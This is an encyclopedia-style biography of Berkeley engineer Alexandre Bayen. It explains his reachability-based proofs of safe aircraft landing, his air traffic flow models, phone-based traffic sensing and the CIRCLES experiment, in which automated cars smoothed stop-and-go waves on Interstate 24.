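# Alexandre Bayen's career in aircraft control, traffic research and university leadership

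## Education, academic posts and honors

Alexandre Bayen, born in Paris in 1974, is a French engineer and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on the mathematics of controlling aircraft and road traffic. Since January 1, 2024, he has directed the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS), a University of California institute spanning the Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses. According to his official CITRIS biography, *Alexandre Bayen*, he also holds the Liao-Cho Innovation Endowed Chair at Berkeley, has professorships in the departments of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences and of Civil and Environmental Engineering, and is a faculty scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. He directed Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies from 2014 to 2021 and led the academic side of the Berkeley Space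 Center, a research campus planned for NASA land at Moffett Field. Outside the university, he is probably best known for two traffic projects: Mobile Millennium, which used drivers' phones as traffic sensors, and CIRCLES, which put 100 partly automated cars on a Nashville freeway to smooth out stop-and-go driving.

### Training in France and California

Bayen received an engineering degree in applied mathematics from École Polytechnique in July 1998. The school comes under the French defense ministry, and its students do military training as part of the course, which helps explain his officer's rank. He then completed a master's degree in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University in June 1999. Both dates come from eComm's *Alex Bayen*, a speaker biography for a 2011 communications conference and the most exact account of his early career.

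He stayed at Stanford for a doctorate under Claire Tomlin, a control theorist known for her work on hybrid systems. These systems change continuously but also switch between distinct modes, as an aircraft does when the pilot moves the flaps. Academic Tree, an online genealogy of researchers, lists his dissertation as "Computational control of networks of dynamical systems: Application to the National Airspace System", which is the American network of airspace, airports and control centers. Academic Tree dates the doctorate to 2003 and eComm to December of that year, while CITRIS gives 2004. Most likely, Bayen finished in December and Stanford conferred the degree in the new year.

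During his doctorate, Bayen was also a visiting researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, near Stanford. His CITRIS and eComm biographies date this to 2000–2003, while other accounts start it in 2001. The earlier date is only slightly better supported, because the two biographies share whole sentences and probably come from one original, and neither is a NASA record.

In January 2004 Bayen returned to France for a year as research director of the Autonomous Navigation Laboratory at LRBA, the defense ministry's ballistics and aerodynamics laboratory in Vernon. CITRIS's biography describes him as still holding the rank of major there, while TU Delft's *Seminar Smart & Sustainable mobility by honorary doctorates* (2025) and Oliver Wyman Forum's *Alexandre Bayen* describe him as retired with that rank. The latter adds the abbreviation "IPA", for *ingénieur principal de l'armement*, a technical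 officer's grade in the French corps of weapons engineers that corresponds to major.

### Control theory and partial differential equations

Two bodies of mathematics run through everything Bayen has done since. Control theory is the mathematics of choosing inputs, such as thrust or braking, so that a system behaves as wanted. The engineer first writes down the system's state, a list of numbers that fixes what it will do next, and then its inputs, the quantities that a pilot or a computer can adjust. A landing study by Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues, *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation* (2007), offers a compact example. The state *x* of the aircraft has three components: speed *V*, altitude *z*, and flight-path angle *γ*, the angle between the aircraft's path and the horizontal. The inputs *u* are engine thrust and the angle at which the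 wing meets the air. The laws of motion then take the form

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*),

which gives the rate of change of the state for every combination of state and input. One line of it, d*z*/d*t* = *V* sin *γ*, is plain geometry: an aircraft flying at 70 meters a second down a three-degree slope loses about 3.7 meters of altitude every second. The control problem is to find a rule that picks *u* from the current *x*, moment by moment, so that the aircraft stays within its limits all the way to the runway.

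Three numbers are enough for that aircraft, but no short list will do for a freeway, where the density of cars differs from one stretch to the next and keeps changing. A partial differential equation is an equation for a quantity of this sort, one that varies with several variables at once. The simplest one for traffic expresses the fact that cars do not appear or vanish between ramps. Write *ρ* for the density of cars at position *s* and time *t*, and *q* for the flow, the number of cars passing that point per minute. Then

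∂*ρ*/∂*t* + ∂*q*/∂*s* = 0.

CITRIS, in *Networks and Distributed Systems*, uses the term "distributed parameter systems" to sum up Bayen's research as a whole. Engineers use the term for systems whose state is spread out over space, such as the density of cars on a road or the depth and current of water in a river.

Bayen's work uses partial differential equations differently in the two halves of his career. In the traffic and river projects, they describe the system itself. In the aircraft work, the ordinary differential equation for d*x*/d*t* given above describes the system, and a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation is used to find which states are safe. Its solution is a function of speed, angle, altitude and time, whose sign separates the states that can lead to danger from those that do not.

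The later work also uses estimation, which combines scattered measurements with the equation to reconstruct the state everywhere else. A controller needs the state before it can act on it, and nobody can measure a road or a river everywhere.

### Two departments at Berkeley

Berkeley hired Bayen in 2005 as an assistant professor of civil and environmental engineering. Yang (2008), in the university press release *UC Berkeley and Nokia turn mobile phones into traffic probes*, gave his exact title as assistant professor of systems engineering within that department. Systems engineering is defined more by its methods than by the things it studies, which helps explain the appointment of someone with two degrees in aeronautics.

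The footnotes to the 2007 landing study also list Bayen only in civil engineering, and they list Tomlin, his former adviser, at both Stanford and Berkeley's EECS department. So within about two years of Bayen's arrival, the two were colleagues at Berkeley, though not yet in the same department.

Bayen's appointment in EECS came after the one in civil engineering. His eComm biography from 2011, when he was already an associate professor, lists only civil engineering. Yang (2012) reported in *New CITRIS Video of Floating Sensor Network launch* on May 9, 2012, that he held joint appointments in both departments. If the eComm biography was up to date, the EECS appointment began in 2011 or the first months of 2012.

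Berkeley's releases don't explain the joint appointment, but the reason was probably the change in his research. "CITRIS almost instantaneously changed the course of my work and academic career," Bayen recalled when CITRIS announced him as its next director in December 2023. Soon after he joined the faculty, conversations with the institute's leaders had persuaded him that moving sensors, especially phones, could supply data for the equations he already knew. These were nonlinear hyperbolic partial differential equations, in which disturbances travel at finite speed, as a wave of braking does along a road. Mobile Millennium and the Floating Sensor Network followed, and both projects needed a good deal of computing.

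The floating sensor project drew on both EECS and civil engineering. On the day of Yang's 2012 release, the team put 100 floats into the Sacramento River at Walnut Grove, California. Each was a watertight capsule about a foot long with a GPS-equipped phone inside, and 40 had propellers to steer around obstacles, since drifting sensors tend to get stuck on the banks. Every few seconds the phones sent their positions to a supercomputing center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where the researchers ran hundreds of parallel versions of a model of the river and its delta. They combined the results with the float data into one estimate of how the water was moving, which is estimation in the sense described above. The lead graduate student, Andrew Tinka, was a doctoral candidate in EECS, and Qingfang Wu, who extended the river model to take in float data, was a student in civil engineering.

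The National Science Foundation's record of Bayen's presidential award, *Alexandre M. Bayen*, lists him under its Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering with the year 2009, when his only department was civil engineering. With his later joint appointment, the university seems to have recognized a shift toward computer science that he had already made.

Bayen received tenure and became an associate professor in 2010, became a full professor in 2014, and took up the Liao-Cho chair, a donor-funded professorship, in 2015. Biographies from the period are consistent with these dates but do not confirm each one. Yang listed him as an assistant professor in November 2008, and eComm listed him as an associate professor in 2011. By the supercomputing conference SC17, in 2017, he was Liao-Cho Professor in both departments. According to the same series of biographies, he had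 published over 100 articles by 2011, over 200 by 2017 and over 250 by January 2025, along with five books that he wrote or edited.

### Honors

Bayen's first notable prize was Stanford's William F. Ballhaus Prize, an award in aeronautics and astronautics, which he received in 2004 for his doctoral work. His later awards were for research he began after leaving Stanford.

In 2009 the National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, its main grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching. Neurotree dates the grant to 2009–2015. It funded work on "Lagrangian sensing", which means measuring a flow with sensors that travel along with it, such as phones in moving cars, rather than fixed ones, such as detectors buried in the road. He received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, which the White House gives to young researchers nominated by federal agencies,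 for the same line of work. NSF's citation mentions "large-scale, mobile, participatory sensing" of traffic and rivers, as well as his teaching and community service. NSF dates this award to 2009 and CITRIS to 2010, perhaps because one uses the year of the class and the other the year of the announcement.

The Control Systems Society of the IEEE, the international body for electrical engineers, awarded Bayen its Antonio Ruberti Young Researcher Prize in 2013. According to IEEE CSS's *Alexandre Bayen*, the prize recognized his work on the control and estimation of partial differential equations, applied to sensing in traffic and in shallow water. The American Society of Civil Engineers awarded him its Walter L. Huber research prize in 2014.

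He became an IEEE Fellow, the organization's highest grade of membership, with the class of 2023. *ITSS Members Elevated to IEEE Fellow as of January 2023* (2022), from the IEEE's society for intelligent transportation systems, gives his citation as "distributed parameter systems control, with applications to mobile sensing and automotive systems", which roughly summarizes his work on ground traffic.

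Bayen then received the IEEE Control Systems Society's Transition to Practice Award, for turning research into something industry can use. The society dates his award to 2023. Some lists of his honors put it in 2024, but IEEE CSS's *Thomas Parisini* shows that the 2024 award went to Parisini, a control engineer at Imperial College London and the University of Trieste. In 2024 Bayen won the Outstanding Research Award of the IEEE's transportation society. According to IEEE ITSS's *Outstanding Research*, it recognized his work on measuring traffic with smartphones and controlling it with automated vehicles. Temple University reported that the transportation society's 2024 Institutional Lead Award, which the same lists credit to Bayen, went to the whole CIRCLES consortium for the "largest open-road traffic control experiment and data capture to date". Bayen shares the credit as the project's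 principal investigator.

Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands gave Bayen an honorary doctorate on January 16, 2025, at the ceremony marking its 183rd anniversary. Bart van Arem, a professor of transport modeling there, had nominated him. According to *Mobility is a matter of choice* in the university newspaper, Delta, van Arem's case was that Bayen had shown that a small proportion of self-driving cars can make the traffic around them smoother and more fuel-efficient.

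Bayen received his latest honor, the medal of the Ordre National du Mérite, on April 2, 2026, at the museum of the Légion d'honneur in Paris. Laura Chaubard, the president of École Polytechnique, presented it. Charles de Gaulle founded the order in 1963, and the President of the Republic confers it for distinguished service in public, private or academic life. According to CITRIS, the institute Bayen runs, the award recognizes his decades of leadership in scientific and university collaboration between France and the United States. His earlier honors from engineering societies were for his research.

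## Proving that an aircraft can land safely

An aircraft can be within all its limits and still have no way of landing safely. If it is flying just above stall speed and descending steeply, it may stall or come down too fast whatever the pilot does. In their 2007 landing study, Bayen, Tomlin and two University of British Columbia researchers, Ian Mitchell and Meeko Oishi, computed the states from which a DC9-30, a twin-engine airliner, can land safely. Their method builds on an algorithm that Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin published in 2005.

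### State, inputs and flight envelope

The state is again the speed *V*, the flight-path angle *γ* and the altitude *z*, and the inputs are the thrust *T* and the wing's angle to the air, called the angle of attack *α*. Besides the equation for altitude, the model has two more, which come from Newton's laws along and across the flight path:

d*V*/d*t* = (*T* cos *α* − *D* − *mg* sin *γ*) / *m*

d*γ*/d*t* = (*T* sin *α* + *L* − *mg* cos *γ*) / (*mV*)

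Here *L* is lift, *D* is drag, *m* is the aircraft's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A larger angle of attack increases lift, which bends the path upwards, but it also increases drag, which slows the aircraft. Beyond a certain angle the wing stalls and the pilot may lose control. For the descent and the flare (the leveling-out in the last 50 feet), the study fixes thrust at idle, a fifth of its maximum, so the angle of attack is the only input left to choose.

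The flight envelope is a box in these three variables. The speed must stay between a minimum set by the stall and a maximum of 83 meters a second, and the path must slope downwards by no more than three degrees. At touchdown, the vertical speed must also stay below a limit that protects the landing gear. Everything outside the envelope is the unsafe set. The controllable set is the part of the envelope from which some choice of inputs keeps the aircraft inside the envelope all the way to the ground. The equations are nonlinear, so no formula gives this set, and the researchers computed it numerically.

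### Solving backwards from the unsafe set

The computation starts from a function *J*₀(*x*) that is positive inside the envelope and zero or negative in the unsafe set. The distance to the nearest limit would do, so *J* can be read as a safety margin. The computer then solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation backwards in time, starting from *J*(*x*, 0) = *J*₀(*x*):

*D*ₜ*J* + min[0, *H*(*x*, *D*ₓ*J*)] = 0, where *H*(*x*, *p*) = max over *u* of *p* · *f*(*x*, *u*).

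The first term, *D*ₜ*J*, is the rate at which *J* changes with time at a fixed state. The gradient *D*ₓ*J*, which replaces *p* in the definition of *H*, gives how steeply the margin rises with speed, angle and altitude. Since *f*(*x*, *u*) is the aircraft's motion under the input *u*, the product *p* · *f*(*x*, *u*) is the rate at which the aircraft gains or loses margin under that input. *H* is the best rate any permitted input can achieve.

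If *H* is positive, some input takes the aircraft away from danger, so the minimum of *H* and zero is zero and *J* doesn't change. If *H* is negative, even the best input reduces the safety margin, and *J* falls as the computation moves further back in time. Suppose an aircraft is flying one meter per second above its stall speed and slows by half a meter per second every second even with the best input. Its *J* reaches zero two seconds back in the computation, because the aircraft will stall in two seconds. Taking the minimum with zero also prevents *J* from rising again, so a flight that leaves the envelope and comes back still counts as unsafe.

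After the computation has gone back by a time *t*, the states with *J* ≤ 0 form the reachable set, from which the aircraft enters the unsafe set within *t* whatever the pilot does. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial on methods of this kind by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), describes the same quantity without the differential equation. The value at a state is the smallest margin along the coming flight when the inputs are chosen to make that margin as large as possible.

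The reachable set grows as the computation moves backward in time, and eventually stops growing. For the DC9-30 with full flaps, it stopped after about 15 seconds of simulated time. The rest of the envelope is the controllable set. It is the largest possible, because the computation removes only states from which no input could keep the aircraft safe.

The same solution gives the permitted inputs. On the boundary of the controllable set, the autopilot has to apply an input that achieves the maximum in *H*. Further inside, it can use other inputs, such as ones chosen for passenger comfort. Bayen and colleagues therefore proposed the method as a filter that overrides an ordinary autopilot only near the boundary. Finding the best input at every state would normally require a search that takes a lot of computation. For this model, they proved that thrust or angle of attack is always at one end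 of its range, which leaves six combinations to check.

*J* can develop creases where its gradient jumps, and at those points the equation has no meaning in the ordinary sense. Two results are therefore needed for the computation to count as a proof. The theory of viscosity solutions, which mathematicians developed in the 1980s, identifies the correct solution. Level set methods, the numerical techniques used in the study, converge to that solution as the grid of computed points gets finer.

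### Flap changes on a DC9-30

Flaps and slats are surfaces that extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed. The stall speed is the speed at which the wing, at its maximum lift, can only just carry the aircraft's weight:

*V*stall = √(2*mg* / (air density × wing area × maximum lift coefficient)).

The study uses a mass of 60,000 kilograms, an air density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter and a wing area of 112 square meters. With a clean wing, meaning no flaps or slats extended, the maximum lift coefficient is about 1.37 and the stall speed is about 79 meters per second. Full flaps raise the coefficient to about 2.57 and lower the stall speed to about 58 meters per second.

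| Flap setting | Maximum lift coefficient | Stall speed (m/s) | Room below the 83 m/s limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean wing | 1.37 | 79.0 | 4.0 |
| Moving from 0 to 25 degrees | 1.67 | 71.6 | 11.4 |
| 25 degrees | 2.27 | 61.5 | 21.5 |
| Moving from 25 to 50 degrees | 2.34 | 60.5 | 22.5 |
| 50 degrees (full flaps) | 2.57 | 57.8 | 25.3 |

Bayen and colleagues also cite a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommendation to fly at no less than 1.3 times the stall speed. It cannot apply to the clean wing here, because the minimum speed would then be 103 meters a second, well above the maximum.

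A landing with flap changes is a hybrid system, since each flap setting has its own lift, drag and envelope. The pilot chooses when to start each change, and the flaps then take 10 seconds to move. During that time, the model uses the average of the lift at the old and new settings.

The researchers worked backward from the last setting, full flaps, and computed its controllable set first. A state in the preceding 10-second transition is safe only if the aircraft can stay within that transition's envelope throughout and finish inside the controllable set for full flaps. With the flaps at 25 degrees, the aircraft is safe if it can land at that setting, start the change to full flaps at once, or fly safely to a state where it can start the change. The researchers then repeated these two steps to find the sets for the first transition and the clean wing.

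Without a flap change, the clean-wing controllable set reaches only a few meters above the ground, and an aircraft any higher cannot land safely in that setting. With switching allowed, the set extends to the top of the computed region. The gain at 25 degrees is small, partly because the aircraft may leave the envelope during the 10 seconds it needs to reach full flaps. The main result is expected, since pilots already know that an airliner needs its flaps to land. The exact boundary is more useful, because a designer can use it to find the speeds, angles and altitudes at which a flap change is still safe. Pilots still set the flaps by hand at the time, and automating that step would require this information.

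### What the proof covers

The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which engineers simulate many landings from different starting states and check that none goes wrong. Bayen and colleagues objected that this gives no guarantee for the starting states in between. A landing from a slightly different speed could still be unsafe. A reachable set covers the whole continuous range of states and every possible input.

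The argument is right in principle, but the Hamilton-Jacobi computation also uses a grid. The theory guarantees that the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, but not how accurate the boundary is on any particular grid. One remedy is to err on the safe side by computing unsafe sets that are guaranteed to be too large rather than too small. Bayen had worked on this with Crück and Tomlin in a 2002 paper.

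A more serious limit is the model's simplicity. The authors wrote that their proofs are "valid only within the limits of this model", which treats the aircraft as a point moving in a vertical plane, with no wind. It also assumes the pilot can set the angle of attack directly and instantly. A real pilot moves the elevator, which changes how fast the aircraft's rotation speeds up or slows down.

To see how much this matters, the researchers made the angle of attack a fourth state variable and let the pilot control only its rate of change, up to 0.35 radians (20 degrees) a second. They computed the controllable set for full flaps only. Aircraft could not land safely if they started with an angle of attack of 1 degree, which gave too little lift, or 17 degrees, from which they either stalled or began to climb. The simpler model therefore classifies some states as safe only because it ignores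 the time a rotation takes.

They stopped at four variables because computing power was limited. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points, four need 100 million and five need 10 billion. In the late 1990s only two-variable problems were feasible, and by 2007 the limit was four or five.

Bayen and colleagues still thought a civilian airliner could realistically use the method, citing flight tests in which a T-33 and an F-15 had carried out a collision-avoidance maneuver based on reachable sets. Those flights are good evidence that the computations can run on a real aircraft, but weaker evidence for the landing model, which they did not test.

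### Larger models since 2007

Tomlin has since returned to the landing problem as a co-author of *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026). She and her colleagues used the aircraft data from the 2007 paper to study a loss of engine power close to the ground. They added a disturbance force, such as wind, and assumed that it always acts in the worst possible way. They also dropped the strict division into safe and unsafe. The aircraft should normally fly at 66 to 79 meters a second, but it may use the wider range of 61 to 84 for a while, which counts against a fixed limit.

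The second change mattered in practice because, at an altitude of 30 meters, every state from which the aircraft could still land safely lay outside the normal speed range. A strict rule would have excluded them all. In the final version, the aircraft could land safely from as high as 33 meters, touching down at no more than 0.91 meters a second. The model still treats the aircraft as a point with three state variables and takes the angle of attack as a direct input. The computation's fourth variable only tracks the remaining budget. The paper leaves more realistic aircraft models to future work because grid methods scale badly.

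Wang and colleagues still recommend grids mainly for systems with few variables. One of their examples, a car on a race track, has five variables. A landing model in which the pilot controls the rotation through the elevator also has five, so it should now be feasible. A full three-dimensional aircraft model, with sideways motion and roll, is still too large.

Researchers have handled problems with many more variables by replacing the grid with a neural network that approximates *J*. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 variables. However, a trained network always has some error, and if its estimate of *J* is too high, it classifies unsafe states as safe.

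In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of the 2002 paper in a new form by training their network to err on the low side by a chosen margin. They tested it on systems as large as a quadrotor drone with 13 variables, and it misclassified fewer unsafe states than the two methods they compared it with. They also proved that the exact solution of their modified equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe. For the trained network itself, they can only estimate the largest error from a finite number of samples, which is close to the weakness Bayen and colleagues saw in Monte Carlo simulation. The method can now handle much larger systems, but mostly by giving up some of the certainty that was the reason for using it.

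### Modeling the National Airspace System

Bayen's doctoral thesis was about American air traffic as a whole. When he wrote it, 22 regional centers controlled the traffic, each divided into about 20 sectors. A sector controller might talk to 25 or 30 aircraft at a time. Bayen and his co-authors modeled this system with both a Lagrangian model, which follows each aircraft along its path, and an Eulerian model, which counts the aircraft in each piece of airspace without identifying them.

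*Lagrangian Delay Predictive Model for Sector-Based Air Traffic Flow* (Bayen, Grieder and colleagues, 2004) applies the first approach to arrivals at San Francisco. It models each aircraft as a small hybrid system that flies straight at constant speed until the controller gives one of a few commands, such as to slow down, take a detour, take a shortcut or circle in a holding pattern. The model is meant to help space out arrivals and predict when a sector will overload.

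Suppose that aircraft enter a sector every 1.5 minutes but the airport accepts only one every 2 minutes. Each aircraft then has to lose half a minute more than the one before. An aircraft that crosses 100 nautical miles at 432 knots instead of 480 loses about 1.4 minutes, so the sector can handle about three aircraft before controllers further upstream have to start slowing the traffic. In general, the number is

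*N* = *l*(*v*max − *v*min) / [*v*max *v*min (Δ*T*out − Δ*T*in)],

where *l* is the length of the route through the sector, *v*max and *v*min are the highest and lowest speeds, and the two Δ*T* are the times between aircraft leaving and entering. The authors called this the sector's dynamic capacity, since it depends on the traffic as well as on the geography.

To check the model against real traffic, they built a simulator that imitates a controller's decisions, based on hours of observation at the Oakland center. Its flight times differed from recorded ones by 9.2 percent on average, and it reproduced 16 of 20 maneuvers that real controllers had made. In one simulated rush, the last eight aircraft arrived too close together because they needed to slow down while still in Salt Lake City's airspace, where the simulated Oakland controller could not direct them. This is a good reason for centers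 to coordinate, though the test covered only a few sectors and left out climbs and descents.

Finding the best plan for a large area by choosing a separate command for each aircraft is an integer optimization problem, which quickly becomes too hard to solve in real time. In *Eulerian Network Model of Air Traffic Flow in Congested Areas*, Bayen, Raffard and Tomlin therefore treated traffic into Chicago as a density *ρ* along each airway. This density obeys the conservation equation used for cars on a freeway, with the flow *q* equal to *ρv*, where *v* is the speed. Speed on a road depends on the density of traffic, but air traffic controllers can assign it, so it can be optimized.

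Density is an odd way to describe a few dozen aircraft, so the researchers treated each one as spread along the airway, over 30 nautical miles in their main test. Over several hours of real traffic, the predicted counts for ten stretches of airway were off by at most seven aircraft in total. Many of these errors came from aircraft near the boundary between two stretches. The researchers acknowledged as a weakness that their more detailed test used data from the same day to fit and check the model.

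In *Adjoint-Based Constrained Control of Eulerian Transportation Networks*, Bayen, Raffard and Tomlin used the density model to control streams of traffic. They chose the speeds along each airway and the share of traffic that takes each branch at a fork, aiming to land as many aircraft as possible at Chicago while keeping the density below a limit everywhere. In an artificially congested example, uncontrolled traffic exceeded the limit after 27 minutes. The optimized plan avoided this by changing speeds and later sending about half of one stream along another route. Unlike the method in the landing study, this one comes with no guarantee, because it may settle on a good plan rather than the best one.

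At Berkeley, Bayen replaced the continuous density with a count of the aircraft in each cell of a route. In *Network-based optimization algorithms for TFM aggregate flow models*, a set of slides on traffic flow management (TFM), Bayen, Sun and colleagues (2007) divided each route into cells that take one minute to fly through, about eight or nine nautical miles. Each aircraft moves forward one cell per minute unless a controller delays it. The team built the model from a year of traffic data and tested it on a day outside that year, which dealt with the earlier weakness.

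This version controls how many aircraft are in each sector by holding some on the ground and delaying others in the air. A two-hour plan for the whole country has more than five billion variables. Requiring whole numbers of aircraft makes such problems extremely hard to solve, so the researchers allowed fractions. They then split the national problem into about 100,000 smaller ones with some 50,000 variables each, which can be solved in real time, according to the slides.

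## Measuring and smoothing road traffic

Bayen's road research keeps the conservation equation from the airspace model, but it has to work without a controller who can assign speeds, as air traffic controllers can for aircraft. Freeway drivers choose their own speeds, largely according to how close the next car is. Bayen first used phones to estimate how traffic was moving, and later tried to influence it with a small number of automated cars.

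### The traffic equation

Lighthill, Whitham and Richards proposed the standard equation of traffic flow in the 1950s. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, describes it as arguably the most famous fluid model of traffic. It reads

∂*ρ*/∂*t* + ∂*f*(*ρ*)/∂*s* = 0, where *f*(*ρ*) = *ρ* · *v*(*ρ*).

The average speed *v* now depends only on the density *ρ*. On a fairly empty road, adding cars increases the flow *f*. Beyond a critical density, each extra car slows the others so much that the flow falls.

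Suppose each lane carries 30 cars per mile at 60 miles an hour, a flow of 1,800 cars an hour. A jam ahead has 150 cars per mile moving at 6 miles an hour, a flow of 900. A stretch of road that contains the back of the jam gains 900 cars an hour. Turning a mile of free-flowing road into a mile of jam takes 120 extra cars, so the back of the jam moves upstream at 900/120 = 7.5 miles an hour, even though every car in it is moving forward.

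The same model can take the form of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the type that Bayen had used for aircraft safety. Let *N*(*s*, *t*) be the number of cars that have passed position *s* by time *t*. The flow is the rate at which *N* grows at a fixed point, ∂*N*/∂*t*. The density is the rate at which *N* falls along the road, −∂*N*/∂*s*, since the cars between two points have passed the first but not the second. Because the flow equals *f*(*ρ*),

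∂*N*/∂*t* − *f*(−∂*N*/∂*s*) = 0.

*N* has a crease wherever the density jumps, such as at the back of a jam, and the theory of viscosity solutions again identifies the correct solution. *N* also stays constant along each car's path as long as nobody overtakes, so the path of a phone in a moving car provides useful information about the solution.

### Phones as traffic sensors

The usual traffic sensor is a loop detector, a coil of wire in the pavement that registers the cars above it. *Evaluation of traffic data obtained via GPS-enabled mobile phones* (Herrera, Work and colleagues, 2010) reports that California had about 25,000 of them and that 30 percent did not work properly on a typical day. Many loops estimate speed from how many cars pass and how long they cover the coil, and loops record nothing about the road between them. A phone with GPS measures speed directly as it travels through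 a jam, but it cannot count the cars around it, so researchers must infer flow and density from an assumed relationship such as *f*.

Bayen's group tested the idea on February 8, 2008, in a field experiment called Mobile Century. For eight hours, 165 Berkeley students took turns driving 100 rented cars in loops on Interstate 880 near Union City, California, each with a Nokia N95 phone on board. The group wanted these cars to make up 2 to 5 percent of the traffic. The road carried about 6,000 vehicles an hour, so 100 cars each passing every 20 minutes would account for 300 of them, or 5 percent.

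The main partner was Nokia's research center in Palo Alto. The California Center for Innovative Transportation, part of Berkeley's ITS, carried out the work for Caltrans, the state transportation department. *Mobile Century Final Report for TO 1021 and TO1029* (Bayen, 2010) lists Bayen as principal investigator.

A complete record of someone's movements can reveal where they live, even without a name attached. The researchers therefore used virtual trip lines, each defined by a pair of GPS coordinates marking a line across the road. Each phone stored these lines and sent an update only when it crossed one, giving its speed and direction, the time and the line's ID. The researchers put trip lines on major roads but not on the streets around people's homes.

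The updates went through two servers. The first checked that the phone was a genuine participant and removed its identity, but could not decrypt the update. It passed the update to the second server, which decrypted it without receiving the phone's identity. This protects drivers only if nobody combines the two servers' records. Phones could also skip some trip lines at random, to make it harder to link successive updates into a journey. In the experiment every phone sent every update, so the published accuracy does not reflect any accuracy lost by skipping trip lines.

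To check accuracy, the team filmed license plates at both ends of a 6.5-mile section to get the true travel times of 4,268 vehicles. They then calculated travel times from the 17 loop detectors on the section and, for a fair comparison, from 17 trip lines placed at the same spots after the event using the phones' stored tracks. The trip-line estimates almost always fell within one standard deviation of the average true time, while the loop estimates usually fell outside that range because the loops overestimated speed. The two methods differed most in slow traffic. Below 40 miles an hour, only 31 percent of their readings were within 5 miles an hour of each other, compared with 70 percent above 55.

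Herrera and colleagues concluded that phones in 2 to 3 percent of cars are enough to measure traffic speed accurately. That was a strong result for 2008, when few phones had GPS, but it comes from one day on one freeway that already had good detectors for comparison. The student drivers came to know the route well and slowed down for the exits, which may have lowered the speed readings near some ramps.

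Later in 2008, Berkeley, Nokia and the digital map company Navteq expanded the system into a Northern California pilot called Mobile Millennium. Phones that supplied data could now also display the traffic estimates, which gave drivers a reason to take part. The researchers had controlled the number of equipped cars in Mobile Century, but a public service depends on how many people install the software and where they drive.

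### How waves grow, and how one car can damp them

Some jams have no obstacle at their head. As INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023) puts it, a slight tap on the brakes can ripple through a line of cars and bring it to a halt. The Lighthill-Whitham-Richards equation can move such a stop-and-go wave along the road but cannot explain its growth, because it assumes that drivers adjust their speed instantly. For that, researchers use models that follow each car. In one common version, a driver with speed *v* and a gap *h* to the car ahead accelerates at

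d*v*/d*t* = *a*(*v*ahead − *v*)/*h*² + *b*[*V*(*h*) − *v*].

The first term moves the driver's speed toward that of the car ahead. The second moves it toward *V*(*h*), the driver's preferred speed for the gap, and *a* and *b* set how strongly the driver responds to each. Evenly spaced traffic is stable only if *V*′(*h*), the rate at which the preferred speed rises with the gap, is at most *b*/2 + *a*/*h*². If the preferred speed changes sharply with the gap but drivers correct their speed slowly, each one brakes a little more than the one in front and the disturbance grows.

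Japanese researchers showed this with real cars on a circular track. In 2016, a group that included Benedetto Piccoli, Benjamin Seibold, Jonathan Sprinkle, Daniel Work and Maria Laura Delle Monache repeated the experiment in Arizona and tested a way to damp the waves. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes how they put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-meter ring and controlled one of them. In one run a wave was visible after 93 seconds, and the controlled car then damped it by driving more steadily than the cars around it. Bayen was not part of that experiment, but all five later worked with him.

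His lab at Berkeley approached the problem with software called Flow. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a package that connects traffic simulators to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The simulator passes the current traffic conditions to the program, which picks an acceleration for the automated car. The simulator then moves every car, and the program receives a score, which might be higher for smooth traffic and lower for hard braking. Over many simulated drives, the program adjusts a neural network so that high-scoring choices become more likely.

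The Berkeley team used Flow to train a controller that reproduced the Arizona result without copying the hand-designed rule. The team then applied the approach to simulated freeways and city streets. Unlike the landing computation, a trained network provides no proof of safety, so a real car needs a separate safety system.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In 2019 Bayen, Piccoli, Seibold, Sprinkle and Work founded the CIRCLES consortium to try the idea in ordinary traffic. Delle Monache and Jonathan Lee, the project's chief engineer, joined soon afterward. The universities included Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers-Camden. Nissan, Toyota, General Motors and the Tennessee Department of Transportation supported the work, and the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy provided funding.

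Berkeley had long sought to improve traffic by automating cars. In 1997 it helped demonstrate closely spaced platoons of automated cars on a San Diego freeway, but the infrastructure they needed made that approach hard to scale up. CIRCLES aimed to affect everyone on the road by controlling 1 to 3 percent of the vehicles.

The test ran from November 14 to 18, 2022, on Interstate 24 southeast of Nashville. Of the 100 cars, 97 were Nissan Rogues and the rest were Toyota and Cadillac models. All 100 cars together drove 22,752 miles.

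#### What the controllers sensed and commanded

A central server, the Speed Planner, suggested a speed for each part of the road. It received average speeds from the traffic data company INRIX every minute, about three minutes out of date, and a position and speed from each test car every second. The server predicted current conditions from the older data, corrected them with the cars' reports, and averaged the speeds over the stretch ahead:

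target speed at *s* = (1/*w*) ∫ *v*(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *s* to *x* = *s* + *w*,

where *w* is the length of the stretch. If traffic is moving at 60 miles an hour over the first half and 20 over the second, the target is 40. A car that follows it slows down early, opens a gap and can roll through a wave that would otherwise have made it stop. Ahead of a fixed bottleneck, a program trained by reinforcement learning added a zone of lower speeds.

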